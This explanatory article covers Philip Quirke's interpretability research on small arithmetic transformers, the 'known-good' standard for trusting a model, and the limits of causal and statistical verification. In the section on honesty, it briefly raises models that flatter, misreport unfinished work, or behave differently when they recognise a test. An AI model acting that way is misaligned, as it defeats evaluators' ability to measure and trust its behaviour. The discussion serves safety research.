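# Philip Quirke on how understanding small arithmetic models could make AI systems trustworthy

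## Philip Quirke and the small arithmetic models he studies

Philip Quirke is an AI safety researcher who studies very small neural networks trained to add and subtract whole numbers. He and his co-authors work out the procedure a network uses to reach its answers, then check their account by experiment. From this work, they argue that an AI model in general deserves trust when people understand its algorithm, have covered its rare cases and have measured a tiny error rate. They also argue that parts that meet this standard could be used in larger models.

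Quirke spent his earlier career in IT. The profile page *Philip Quirke*, on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, lists work as a software architect and developer, an Agile coach, and a business and data analyst. He entered AI safety through Apart Research, which runs weekend research hackathons and longer fellowships, then worked as a research project manager at FAR.AI, and is now at the AI company Martian. (FAR.AI's page gives his title there as Research Project Manager; Apart Research, in a November 2025 appeal for donations that presents him as a success story, has Research Lead.)

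Quirke's recorded views come from papers, nearly all of which he wrote with others, so he shares the positions in them with his co-authors. Most of the papers are about arithmetic, but two later ones are about policy and research practice. ML Anthology's *Quirke, Philip* page lists a 2025 position paper on requiring leading AI companies to release small "analog" versions of their models. His ACL Anthology page, *Philip Quirke*, lists a 2026 paper on making interpretability research easier to audit.

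### Transformers, and how researchers take them apart

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text. It processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word in an LLM, but in Quirke's models it is a single digit or sign, so 54321+77779=132100 is 18 tokens.

The network turns each token into a list of numbers, which attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers then change. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the "=" sign can bring in information about the two hundreds digits. An MLP layer works on each position separately and combines the information the heads brought there. A set of heads followed by an MLP makes one layer of the transformer. Quirke's first model had only one layer, with three heads, while large models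 have many layers. The network then produces its answer one token at a time, from left to right. This order is awkward for addition because carries move from right to left.

Training adjusts such a network's internal numbers until its answers are right, without anyone writing in the procedure it uses. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover that procedure afterwards. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes the aim as finding a succinct algorithmic process that explains how a model makes decisions on a given task, and notes that the field has no precise notion of what makes such an explanation valid. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a group of connected parts that together carry out a recognisable computation.

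Researchers test a proposed circuit mainly with two experiments, ablation and activation patching. In ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with an average value and checks which answers become wrong. If 28+47 now comes out as 65 instead of 75, that component was probably supplying the carried 1. In activation patching, the researcher copies a component's output from the network's run on one question into its run on another. If copying from 28+47, which has a carry, into 21+47, which has none, changes the second answer from 68 to 78, the copied output held the carry. Both are causal tests because they change the network rather than only observe it. When Quirke and his co-authors call a circuit "verified", they mean that causal experiments support their account of it, which is weaker than a formal proof.

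A transformer that adds five-digit numbers is a toy model, a small network trained on one simple task. It has little practical use, but researchers already know what any correct method has to compute, can generate unlimited test questions, and can inspect every part. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Large models are much harder to explain. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the relevant computations may be spread over many components, and a mechanism that researchers find may be only one of several producing the same behaviour. The survey also describes a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing safety. Quirke's argument about trust has to bridge that gap, and it starts with column addition, which is far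 simpler than what large models do.

### The 2023 hypothesis

The starting point was a puzzle in other people's work. Neel Nanda and colleagues had trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit addition and noticed that its error fell in separate sudden drops, one for each digit of the answer, in an order that varied between training runs. At an Apart hackathon, Quirke (2023), in *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, offered an explanation. The network, he proposed, learns a handful of very simple tasks for each column, more or less independently. Three of them need nothing but the two digits in the column:

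- BaseAdd adds the two digits and drops any carry, so 7+9 gives 6.
- ForceCarry records whether the column produces a carry.
- Sum9 records whether the digits make exactly nine. Such a column produces no carry of its own, but it passes on one that arrives from the right.

Two compound tasks build on these. UseForceCarry adds the neighbouring column's carry, and UseSum9 passes a carry through a column that sums to nine.

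Quirke estimated that BaseAdd alone would get a typical column right 50% of the time, that UseForceCarry would add 45 percentage points, and that UseSum9 would add the last 5. Counting digit pairs confirms these figures. Of the 100 possible pairs, 45 sum to ten or more and 10 sum to nine. In a long addition, a column therefore gets a carry directly from its neighbour 45% of the time, a carry passed along through a column that sums to nine about 5% of the time, and no carry the other half of the time.

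He compared the process to a jigsaw for 60 people, each holding one piece and following no overall plan. Each person places their piece once an adjacent one is down, and the picture still comes together in a rough order. Likewise, the compound tasks can become useful only after the base tasks they depend on, so error would drop at different times for different digits.

This was a hypothesis with a list of proposed tests. One test was to feed in sums like 22222+44944, where only the middle column produces a carry, and find the neurons that respond most strongly. The next step was to set those neurons to zero and see whether the carry disappeared. Quirke had run none of these experiments, citing a lack of time and his limited knowledge of neural network analysis. He also claimed, "without proof", that any other way of dividing up addition would be equivalent.

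### The one-layer model

Later that year, Quirke and Barez (2023) reported their experiments on a one-layer, three-head model of their own in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, which the machine learning conference ICLR published in 2024. Fazl Barez was at Apart Research and the University of Oxford. Quirke and Barez begin their abstract by stating that understanding the inner workings of such models is "vital for their safe and ethical use".

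The model trained on about 1.8 million of the ten billion possible five-digit questions and answered new ones with low error, so it cannot simply have memorised the answers. It adds differently from the way children learn at school, since it has to output the highest digit first and computes each answer digit almost independently, in a single step just before the digit appears. Quirke and Barez tested this by ablating all three attention heads at one step at a time. When they did this at the second of the six steps that matter, 97 of the wrong answers had an error in the second digit only, while the next largest group of errors numbered 7. Ablating the other steps gave similar results, with each mostly damaging its own digit.

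Within a step, the three heads divide the work. For the thousands digit of the answer, the account runs as follows:

1. One head checks whether the tens column produces a carry (two possible results).
2. Another head checks whether the hundreds column produces a carry, sums to nine, or does neither (three results).
3. The remaining head adds the two thousands digits and ignores carries (ten results).
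4. The MLP layer takes the combination, one of 2 × 3 × 10 = 60, and maps it to the right digit.

The evidence for these steps is uneven, but it is strong for the head that adds the digits. On questions with no carries, ablating that head raised the model's loss (a measure of prediction error, where zero is perfect) from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. A loss of 3.7 is worse than chance, since guessing evenly among the ten digits would give about 2.3. Quirke and Barez report no such test for the 60-entry lookup in the MLP, and write that they "haven't proven this experimentally". They also had not worked out why the model learned the highest digits faster than the middle ones.

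The heads divide the work so clearly partly because of how Quirke and Barez chose the model. Versions with two or four heads also learned to add, but with two, one head seemed to do several tasks, and with four, two heads seemed to share a single task. Quirke and Barez chose three because that gave the clearest separation. That was sensible for a first study, but the other versions show that a network can do the same sums in a way that is harder to interpret, and developers don't choose the size of a commercial LLM to make it easy to interpret. However, a second three-head model with a different random start and training method used the same sub-tasks and had the same weaknesses, which makes it less likely that the first was a fluke.

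### A rare failure

The four steps above contain a flaw. The model computes each digit from that digit's column and the two columns to its right, which is usually enough. In 45+55, the tens column sums to nine and the units column produces a carry, so the hundreds digit correctly becomes 1. In 445+555, the thousands digit should also be 1, because the carry from the units passes through the tens and then the hundreds. But the units column is three places away from the thousands, so the model doesn't use it. The tens and hundreds columns each sum to nine and produce no carry of their own, so the thousands digit stays at 0, and the paper's pseudocode, worked through by hand, gives 0 instead of 1000.

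A carry that passes through several digits in a row is called a carry cascade, and the one-layer model fails on long ones. Quirke and Barez report that they predicted this rare failure from their analysis and confirmed it by experiment. When they split the training questions by the tasks each one needs, the model had low loss on short cases like 45+55 and high loss on cascades like 445+555. The 2023 hypothesis was that a network would learn UseSum9 last, but this model learned only the short form. Quirke and Barez assume that the model was too small to learn more and so favoured the common cases, though they did not test that explanation in the paper.

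One of their own tables seems to conflict with this result, because it gives a lower final training loss for questions that need UseSum9 (below 0.001) than for plain column sums. Quirke and Barez call the numbers at this level of detail "not very informative", since the question types occur at such different rates. The table also does not separate short cascades from long ones. The evidence for the failure therefore comes from the comparison between short and long cascades and from the algorithm itself, which could not get the long ones right.

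*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that the one-layer model is approximately 99% accurate, which is about what the flaw would produce. In random five-digit questions, a carry passes through two or more columns in a row roughly 1.35% of the time, and a model that followed the two-column rule perfectly would still get those questions wrong.

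The one-layer model's errors follow a pattern, though its 99% accuracy would pass for mastery on many tests. Someone who knows its algorithm can predict which questions it will get wrong, which the score alone does not show. Random testing would have found some failures, since the model gets about one question in a hundred wrong. If a model failed only on the longest cascades, its score would be higher still and a modest random test could easily miss the problem. Quirke and colleagues cite the one-layer failure as showing "the importance of understanding and testing all edge cases for trustworthiness", an edge case being a rare input that needs a computation most inputs do not need. They responded with a two-layer model and a standard they named "known-good", which requires an understood algorithm, tested edge cases and no known failures.

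In the one-layer paper, Quirke and Barez also suggested reusing trusted parts, the other half of the later argument, in future work. They proposed starting a multiplication model from addition modules that researchers had already verified, and thought larger language models might benefit from having components like their addition circuit built in.

The paper that took up both ideas has changed its title twice. It appeared in February 2024 as *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (the 2024 trust paper). It became *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* in February 2025 and *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* in October 2025 (together, the 2025 versions). By July 2026 its authors had rewritten the text again under the same title (the 2026 revision). The claims also changed, so the 2026 revision may not make every claim found in the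 2024 trust paper.

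## The "known-good" standard for trusting a model

### Three conditions, in two wordings

In the first wording of the 2024 trust paper, Quirke and colleagues called a model known-good at a task if it met three conditions:

1. People understand the model's algorithm for the task and the circuits that carry it out.
2. They have identified and tested all possible edge cases. As a rule of thumb, the model should answer a million questions without error.
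3. The model has no known failure modes.

A later 2024 wording replaced the last condition with a requirement that the model be 99.9999% accurate ("six nines"), or wrong at most once in a million answers. The abstract kept the phrase "no known failure modes", which is not equivalent to the accuracy requirement. A model can have no known failures because nobody has looked hard, whereas somebody has to test the model to get an accuracy figure. But a model can meet the accuracy requirement despite a failure, even a known one, if the failure is rare enough. Only the condition on edge cases would then stop the model from passing.

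Neither wording specifies how much of a network people must explain before they "understand" it, so that part is a judgement call. Quirke and colleagues applied the standard to their own models. They trained seven mixed models, which do both addition and subtraction. All seven reached five or six nines of accuracy and contained the sub-tasks the researchers expected, but the researchers declined to call any of them known-good because they did not yet fully understand the algorithm.

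The paper's emphasis later moved from trust to explanation. Quirke and colleagues removed the words "trust" and "verified" from its title in February 2025. Their known-good verdicts date from 2024, and the tables of models in the 2026 revision do not grade any model as known-good. The tables give each model's failures per million questions, with a 95% confidence interval.

### The argument from edge cases

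The case for the standard begins with the number of possible questions. There are ten billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, and Quirke and colleagues write that exhaustive testing "may be infeasible". That is debatable for five digits. They report training runs of up to 4 million questions, lasting up to 35 minutes, on a T4, a modest graphics processor. At that rate, one T4 would take about two months to process ten billion questions, and testing is faster than training. But covering every ten-digit addition at the same rate would take more than a billion years.

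Addition also has a formal description that greatly reduces the number of cases to check. For carrying, each column is in one of the same three states as in the one-layer model: it produces a carry, sums to nine (and so passes on any carry from the right), or does neither. Quirke and colleagues call this three-way label TriCase. To find out whether a carry reaches a given digit, one checks the columns to its right in turn, moving past any that sum to nine, until one gives a definite answer. A five-digit sum therefore has only 3^5 = 243 possible carry patterns, and a ten-digit sum has 59,049, few enough for a person with a computer to go through them all. Quirke and colleagues sorted their questions more coarsely, by how many columns in a row a carry passes through. They also wrote test questions by hand to cover every edge case and kept them out of the training data.

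But a list like this helps only if the network groups questions the same way. Full cascades, in which a carry starts in the units and crosses every other column, account for 450,000 of the ten billion five-digit sums. A researcher who tries a few dozen of them learns about the rest only if the network handles 55555+44445 and 12345+87655 with the same circuit, and it might have learned the repeated digits as a special case. So the edge-case tests depend on understanding the algorithm, which is the main reason for asking for both. If researchers know which circuit handles each kind of question, they have reason to expect right answers to questions nobody has tested. A high score alone is a much weaker reason, as the one-layer model's failure on cascades had already suggested.

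### What a million questions can show

The following calculation, which is not from Quirke's papers, estimates how much the million-question test adds on its own. It assumes that every digit is random. Since 45% of digit pairs produce a carry and 10% sum to nine, the probability of a full cascade in an n-digit sum is 0.45 × 0.1^(n−1).

| Digits in each number | How often a full cascade occurs | Expected number in a million questions |
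|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 22,000 | 45 |
| 6 | 1 in 220,000 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.2 million | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1 in 2.2 billion | 0.00045 |

For five digits, Quirke and colleagues give a frequency of 0.002%, or 20 in a million, less than half the figure in the table. At either frequency, a million random questions would expose a five-digit model that failed every full cascade. At ten digits, the test would almost certainly contain no full cascades. A ten-digit model could get every one of them wrong and still be right more than 99.9999999% of the time, far more often than the standard requires.

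A wider gap could also go unnoticed. Suppose a ten-digit model carried correctly across up to six columns whose digits sum to nine, but never across seven. It would still have about an 87% chance of answering a million random questions without an error.

A model with a perfect score may also still make ordinary errors. If a model answers a million random questions without a mistake, its true error rate is below roughly 3 in a million, with 95% confidence, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. Quirke and colleagues use a two-sided interval in the 2026 revision, which puts the limit slightly higher, at 3.69 in a million. A million correct answers are therefore not enough to establish six nines at 95% confidence, which would take about three million. The later 2024 wording is looser still because it allows one mistake. A model with a true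 error rate of two in a million would pass about 41% of the time.

Something like this seems to have happened with a six-digit model. It passed its million-question test in the 2024 trust paper, but the 2026 revision lists a model with the same seed and length of training as having two failures per million, one more than the standard allows. The model itself may not have changed, since chance could easily produce a difference that small.

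These limits apply only to the kind of question in the test. Quirke and colleagues enriched their training data with rare cases, and if they had done the same with the million test questions, a run without errors would be much stronger evidence about cascades. The results suggest that the test questions were close to random. In the 2026 revision, the one-layer five-digit model has 12,621 failures per million. A model that failed whenever a carry had to pass through two or more columns would get about 13,500 per million wrong on random questions, and far more on questions enriched with cascades. For the ten-digit models, nearly all the evidence on the longest cascades therefore comes from the hand-built cases and the account of the circuits.

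A model's error rate on random questions could be a poor guide to how often it would be wrong for someone doing accounts, because people don't type random digits into an adding machine. Adding one cent to 999.99, for example, causes a full cascade of carries, as does 99999+1.

### Verified, but not proved

In a footnote to the 2024 trust paper, Quirke and colleagues explain that they call a circuit "verified" when they have empirical evidence that it "reliably and causally" contributes to the model's output in an understandable way. In software engineering, "verified" often means mathematically proven, so a reader from that field could easily think the paper claims more than it does.

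To call a model known-good is to make two claims. The first is that the algorithm is correct, which follows from the rules of arithmetic. As a check, Quirke and colleagues wrote the algorithm as a Python program, which did a million additions without error. The second claim is that the network follows the algorithm, and only experiments support that. If researchers ablate a node and the network starts getting cascades wrong, they have shown that the node matters for cascades, but not that it gives the right output for all 100 digit pairs, or that no other part of the network interferes on questions they didn't test.

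A formal proof would settle such doubts for every input it covers. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) obtained such proofs for much simpler tasks. The method uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Somani translates a circuit into these conditions and uses the solver to look for an input that the circuit gets wrong. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the circuit is correct on the whole set of inputs. If one exists, the solver can return it as a counterexample.

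In the May 2026 version, Somani applied this to a transformer with about 8,000 parameters. One task was to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation, and the other was to choose between two kinds of closing bracket. Each had just 128 possible inputs. For both circuits, Somani proved four things:

- The circuit makes the right choice on every input.
- Irrelevant content does not affect the choice.
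- Every connection in the circuit is necessary.
- The choice survives small changes to the circuit's final internal values.

Somani acknowledges that with only 128 inputs, running them all would be enough to check that the model makes the right choices. The solver is more useful for the small internal changes, because there are infinitely many of them and testing could not cover them all.

By July, Somani had proved the same four properties for closing quotations in a model the size of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The proof covers 1,280 listed prompts. To make the proof possible, Somani removed the model's normalisation layers (which keep internal values in a steady range) and replaced the attention head in the circuit with a short program. The proof is therefore about the rebuilt model, and Somani does not claim that the original attention head worked the same way.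 Somani also makes no claim about prompts outside the list, where the solver found a counterexample.

After removing the normalisation layers but before replacing the attention head, Somani tried the more usual approach of searching the trained network for a circuit and testing it on new prompts. The search used 768 prompts and found a quotation circuit that, with everything outside it removed, got 511 of 512 new prompts right. This result is a warning to anyone who relies on causal experiments and a good score, although it concerns an isolated circuit, not the full model's errors.

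Somani's proofs give certainty about 1,280 prompts, while the addition work gives strong evidence about ten billion sums. Combining the two would be hard because a proof for five-digit addition would have to cover vastly more inputs, and Quirke's models use softmax attention, a standard component whose exponentials make it difficult to translate for a solver. The lack of a proof may matter less for addition than for most tasks, because the carry patterns give researchers a good idea of where to look for mistakes.

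### Tasks whose edge cases nobody can list

Quirke and colleagues write that "some tasks" fit an existing formal framework from which people can identify all the edge cases. They do not claim that every task could meet the standard. Many tasks that matter for AI safety, such as honesty, have no such framework.

With addition, the question alone determines the right answer. But whether a statement is honest depends on what the speaker takes to be true, so the same false sentence could be a lie from one model and a mistake from another. A tester who sees only the text can't always tell which. To check a model's algorithm for honesty, a tester would first need a way to find out what the model represents as true, which isn't necessary for checking addition.

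Listing the edge cases would be harder still. Researchers could list flattery, role-play, reports on work that the model did not finish, and questions where a false answer would earn a better grade. But they have no equivalent of the three column states, so they couldn't tell when the list was complete. "All possible edge cases" would mean only the cases people had thought of, and developers already test models that way.

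A million test questions would then give an error rate for only those kinds of question. A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently when it does not detect one, a problem that does not arise with an adding model. The statistics above are valid only if the test questions are a fair sample of the questions the model will meet in use, and they would not be if the model behaved this way.

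Somani takes a similar view of the limits of proof in the essay *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Proofs can cover a bounded, formally specified set of inputs. But Somani argues that nobody can prove a large model will never produce harmful output, even with an agreed formal definition of "harmful", because there are far too many possible inputs. Somani compares the problem to verifying a web browser. Nobody can prove that Chrome will never crash, but engineers can prove that particular routines in it handle memory safely.

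The same approach might make the known-good standard somewhat useful for honesty, if researchers picked a narrow enough claim. One candidate is that the model tells the user the same number a calculator returned to it. The right answer is clear, and researchers could list most of the awkward cases (very long numbers, minus signs, error messages) and look for the circuit that copies the digits. A model could meet the standard on this task and still be dishonest about other things.

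## How well the addition circuits have been verified

### Adding from left to right

In 555+448, the first digit of the answer depends on the last column of the question, because the carry from 5+8 passes through two columns that sum to nine. A network that writes its answer from left to right needs to know about that carry before it writes anything. The one-layer model looked only two columns to the right, so it got sums like this wrong. Quirke and colleagues' two-layer models get them right, and the 2026 revision explains how with four terms:

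- **SA**, the digit sum, adds the two digits in a column and drops any carry. It is the 2023 hypothesis's BaseAdd under a new name.
- **ST**, the three-valued carry, is the TriCase label: 1 for a carry, 0 for none, and "uncertain" for a column that sums to nine.
- **TriAdd** combines the ST values of neighbouring columns. If the left-hand value is 0 or 1, it stands. If it is uncertain, the right-hand value replaces it.
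- **SV**, the resolved carry, is the result of applying TriAdd across all the columns to the right. It is always 0 or 1, because nothing can carry into the units column, so an uncertain value there counts as 0.

For 555+448, the values are:

| | Hundreds (5+4) | Tens (5+4) | Units (5+8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| ST | uncertain | uncertain | 1 |
| SV | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each answer digit is the column's SA plus the SV of the column to its right, again dropping any carry:

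1. The thousands digit has no column of its own, so it is just the SV of the hundreds column, which is 1.
2. The hundreds digit is 9 + 1, which gives 0.
3. The tens digit is also 9 + 1, which gives 0.
4. The units digit is 3, and the answer is 1003.

If the question were 555+444, the units column would also sum to nine. Every SV would then be 0 and the answer would be 0999, so changing the last digit of the question changes all four digits of the answer.

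This method is exact for numbers of any length. It's much harder to show that a trained network uses it.

### The 2024 map

Quirke and colleagues arrived at two layers by trial and error. Adding attention heads to the one-layer network did not fix it, nor did adding extra tokens before the answer to give it more steps to calculate in. Putting more cascades in the training data made it learn faster but no better. The smallest network that made a large difference had two layers of three heads each. The second layer probably helps because combining carries takes two stages. Heads in the first layer can read only the raw digits, while heads in the second can read what the first layer computed at earlier positions.

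A five-digit model of this shape, trained on data enriched with rare cases, answered a million questions without error. In the 2024 trust paper, Quirke and colleagues mapped its circuit and found that it used 34 nodes (19 attention heads and 15 MLP layers), compared with 21 in the one-layer model. A node is one attention head or MLP layer acting at one token position. Many of the extra nodes act before the question ends. One classifies the hundreds column as soon as the network reads the second number's hundreds digit, and others handle the tens and units as those digits arrive. At the "=" sign, the network classifies the two highest columns and has to produce the first digit of the answer. It calculates each digit sum later, just before producing the corresponding answer digit.

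This was Quirke and colleagues' third account of the algorithm. In the first, the network made the same yes-or-no checks as the one-layer model (whether a column carries and whether it sums to nine) and combined them for every possible cascade. They abandoned that account because the network seemed to have too few active nodes before the first answer digit to make all those checks, though they based this judgment on intuition, not a test.

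Under the second hypothesis, the network stored each column's full sum, from 0 to 18, added in the carries and had every answer digit ready by the "=" sign. The researchers liked this design and conceded that it reflected their own "(human) values for good code". Experiments showed that the network still calculated its digit sums one at a time while writing the answer. Training rewards a network for getting the next digit right, and tidying up a method that already worked would have earned no extra reward.

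Quirke and colleagues built the third account by adjusting a pseudocode version until it matched their experimental results, so those results are weaker evidence than if the account had come first, though still informative. In one ablation, they knocked out a head that acts when the network processes the last digit of the second number. The four highest digits of the answer became unreliable but the two lowest did not, as one would expect if the head helps to supply the carry out of the tens column. They also recorded the simplest kind of question that each ablation broke, and found that some nodes mattered only for rare cascades.

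The other main evidence came from principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces a node's long list of output numbers to the few directions in which they vary most. Quirke and colleagues plotted the outputs of several heads this way, with one dot per question. The dots fell into three groups that matched the three values of ST. For two other heads, the dots formed only two groups, and the researchers could not tell whether the network used a two-valued or a three-valued signal there. They had no similar tool for the MLP layers.

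Activation patching showed that the model repeats work when it calculates the hundreds digit of the answer. By then it has already resolved the carry from the tens column and could reuse the result, but it calculates the simple carry again from the two tens digits and relies on the earlier result only when the two results differ. Quirke and colleagues think this is because the network learned the simple rule early, which was enough for about 90% accuracy, and added the correction later. The repeated calculation is a good reason not to assume that a network's circuit matches the simplest algorithm for the task.

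On this evidence, Quirke and colleagues declared their addition models known-good.

### The step that patching had not confirmed

According to the 2026 revision, earlier analyses had not causally confirmed the multi-digit carry. The 2024 patching results show this gap by listing each head's supposed role beside the experimental finding. The head that acts on the last digit of the second number was supposed to combine the tens and units columns, but the experiment showed that it responds to the two units digits and supplies a carry. Another head, at the "=" sign, was supposed to combine four columns, but the reported finding covers only the digits of one.

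Quirke and colleagues described all these results as consistent with their account. The results were equally consistent with a simpler account, in which each head outputs information about a single column and that information is combined elsewhere.

The design of a transformer supports the same conclusion. The ablations had shown that results from earlier positions affect later digits. Only a second-layer head could have carried those results there, but all the heads in that list of results are in the first layer, where a head cannot use anything that another node has calculated at an earlier position.

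To confirm the multi-digit carry, an experiment has to separate a column's own ST from its resolved carry. The sums 555+448 and 555+444 would do this. Both have 5+4 in the hundreds and tens columns, so the ST values for those columns are "uncertain" in both sums, and only their resolved carries differ. If copying a node's output from the first sum into the second changes the thousands digit from 0 to 1, that output must contain information from the units column, not just the hundreds column.

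For the 2026 revision, Quirke and colleagues ran deeper patching experiments on four models. Besides ordinary activation patching, they used edge path-patching, which changes only the signal from one node to another and so tests a connection instead of a whole node. They also ran controls to check that patching itself did not cause the effects. The experiments confirmed that the networks resolve carries across several digits and ruled out several other mechanisms.

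The 2024 verdict was probably right about the five-digit model, but Quirke and colleagues reached it before they had good evidence for one of its conditions. They could not have detected this gap from the model's score. The step they lacked evidence for was also the most important one to get right, because the one-layer model had failed on long carries and this was the main reason for building a larger one. If people can declare an algorithm understood while its hardest step is still a guess, the known-good standard needs a stricter test of understanding than it had in 2024.

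### Keeping only the mapped nodes

Ablating one node at a time shows whether the network needs that node, but not whether the mapped nodes are enough to do the addition. In the 2026 revision, Quirke and colleagues tested this by keeping the mapped nodes and ablating everything else. A five-digit addition model retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with 0% when they kept a random set of nodes of the same size.

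The comparison with random nodes is weaker evidence than it looks. A five-digit model has 144 nodes (18 token positions, each with two layers of three heads and an MLP). If the map was about as large as in 2024, it covered about a quarter of them. The model needs at least one node for each of its five digit sums, and a random quarter of the nodes would include any particular five less than once in a thousand tries. The random set was therefore almost certain to fail, and its score of zero shows only that not every set of that size works. A harder test would swap a few of the mapped nodes for unmapped ones at the same positions.

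The 0.94 accuracy is good evidence that the map contains most of the circuit. But the model normally makes almost no errors, and without the unmapped nodes it got about six answers in a hundred wrong. Some of those errors may come from the experiment itself, because replacing a hundred outputs with averages puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. Others may come from removing nodes that belong on the map.

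The score of 0.94 is also weak evidence about cascades. On random questions, a circuit that ignored every carry through two or more columns would still be right nearly 99% of the time, so a map that handles long cascades badly could get that score. The patching experiments are much better evidence of how the model handles cascades.

The same test went worse for subtraction. When Quirke and colleagues applied it to a six-digit mixed model, the nodes on the model's map retained only about 0.5 of its accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer, such as 325−123, and about 0.37 on those with a negative answer, such as 325−456. Accuracy recovered when they put back roughly ten nodes that ablation had missed.

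Ablation had missed these nodes because they matter only as a group. Suppose two nodes supply the same borrow. If either one is ablated, the other still supplies it and the answer stays right, so neither node is added to the map. The answer goes wrong only when both are ablated. A node's absence from such a map is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use it, though its presence is good evidence that the network does.

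This kind of duplication can easily arise in subtraction. The network has to write the sign of the answer first, so it must work out which number is larger before it writes any digits. It can do this with the same three-valued labels it uses for borrowing, or by comparing the digits directly. Quirke and colleagues found both methods in their mixed models, which sometimes used one method for some digits and the other for the rest.

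They also found a shortcut based on the first digit of the question. If that digit is an 8 or a 9, the answer is more likely to be positive, and the network uses this to guess the sign, though the guess is sometimes wrong. An exact subtraction algorithm doesn't need this guess, so a map of only that algorithm would leave out part of what the network does.

The missing nodes suggest that Quirke and colleagues were right not to call their mixed models known-good in 2024. But they had also used ablation to map the addition models, and the two-layer addition model also calculates some carries twice. Its map did much better in the 2026 test, but with a result of 0.94, it could still be missing a few nodes too.

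### From four models to 46

The 2026 revision covers 46 models, which differ in operation, number of layers, length of numbers and random seed (the starting point for training). Of these, 29 make fewer than ten errors per million questions. Quirke and colleagues found the same circuit skeleton in all 27 accurate models that do addition, including those that also do subtraction.

Quirke and Barez had studied only two one-layer models when they concluded that transformers trained on addition converge on a consistent algorithm. Evidence from 27 models is a much firmer basis for a general claim, and it makes coincidence an unlikely explanation.

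A shared skeleton is not the same as identical wiring. Earlier versions of the paper already recorded differences between the addition models:

- Some use two heads to calculate each digit sum, while others manage with one.
- Different models use different heads to classify the columns as the question comes in.
- Some calculate a simple yes-or-no carry alongside ST, while others do without it for some or all digits.

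A researcher therefore cannot use the map of one model to tell what each head does in another. The sub-tasks carry over, but someone has to find them again in each model. Quirke and colleagues have automated part of this search with software that records which digits each head attends to and which sub-task it seems to perform. They have published the software and the models, so other researchers can check the maps.

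Independent evidence is thinner. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) examined a different type of two-layer network, called encoder-only, and found that it also splits addition into separate parts, with the first layer mostly adding the digits in each column. This supports the general idea that small transformers break addition into sub-tasks. But the study doesn't test the left-to-right algorithm, because encoder-only models don't write their answers one token at a time and so don't have to resolve the longest carry first.

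Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a few models in depth, ran some tests on a single seed, and have weak evidence for long numbers. The first limit matters most for the resolved carry, which they tested by patching in four models, although they found the skeleton in 27. For the other 23, the evidence is that the expected parts are present. It's reasonable to think that these parts work the same way in all 27, but the 2024 results show how easily researchers can assign a node a plausible role that experiments haven't confirmed.

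The other two limits overlap. An earlier version of the paper covers 44 models, 16 of which do only addition. Those 16 use only three seeds, and there is only one model for each length from seven digits up. We therefore can't tell from these models whether another 12-digit model would work the same way as the one listed.

Accuracy also becomes less consistent as the numbers get longer. In that version, the addition models for seven to ten digits made no errors in a million questions, those for 11 to 13 digits made between one and three, the 14-digit model made 199, and the 15-digit model made ten. The 15-digit model's circuit has 151 nodes, about four times as many as a five-digit model's. Random questions almost never contain the longest cascades, so confidence in these models has to come mainly from understanding their circuits, which Quirke and colleagues have tested least.

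## From small verified models to large language models

### Copying an addition circuit into a larger model

In the 2024 trust paper, Quirke and colleagues hoped that once researchers had verified a circuit for addition, they could build it into a larger model and have less left to verify. Similarly, a programmer who has tested a sorting routine can use it in a hundred programs without testing it again.

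They tried this with subtraction. They trained an accurate addition model and copied its weights into the first two layers and first three heads of an untrained model, usually one with three layers of four heads. Then they trained the whole network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. In the 2026 revision, Quirke and colleagues give the counts for one sample model, which used 96 nodes and had 48 copied ones:

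| Type of question | Nodes used | Copied nodes among them |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 | 40 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 | 29 |

At least 34 of the copied nodes must therefore have served both addition and positive-answer subtraction. This makes sense because all three types of question turn a pair of digits into a single digit. Given 7 and 4, a node that used to supply only 1 (the last digit of 7+4) can learn to supply 3 (for 7−4) and 7 (for 4−7, after borrowing ten) as well. Researchers call a node that performs several tasks polysemantic. The last layer of the network then selects the result that matches the type of question.

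The same counts show why the saving was smaller than it looks. Of the 61 nodes the new model used for addition, 19 did not come from the addition model, and six of the copied nodes no longer helped with addition. Because the addition circuit was no longer the one researchers had checked, they would have to check it again. They would also have to test each polysemantic node on its new tasks and work out how the network selects between the results, a step an addition-only model does not need.

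Quirke and colleagues studied that choice in a six-digit mixed model. When they copied everything involved in the choice from an addition question into a subtraction question, the model gave the addition digit 96% of the time. But they found no single direction in the network's internal values that worked as a switch.

Accuracy did not reliably carry over either. These models all have three layers of four heads:

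| Digits | Errors per million, trained from scratch | Errors per million, started from addition weights |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 in addition, 6 in subtraction | 4 in addition, 1 in subtraction |
| 8 | 0 and 7 | 50 and 1,196 |
| 9 | 1 and 33 | 1 and 4 |
| 11 | 0 and 13 | 11,066 and 1,120 |

Each entry is a single training run, and the runs differ in length and, in most cases, random seed, so the table can't show which approach works better on average. But the 11-digit model got more than 1% of additions wrong, nearly as many as the flawed one-layer model, even though it started from the weights of a highly accurate addition model.

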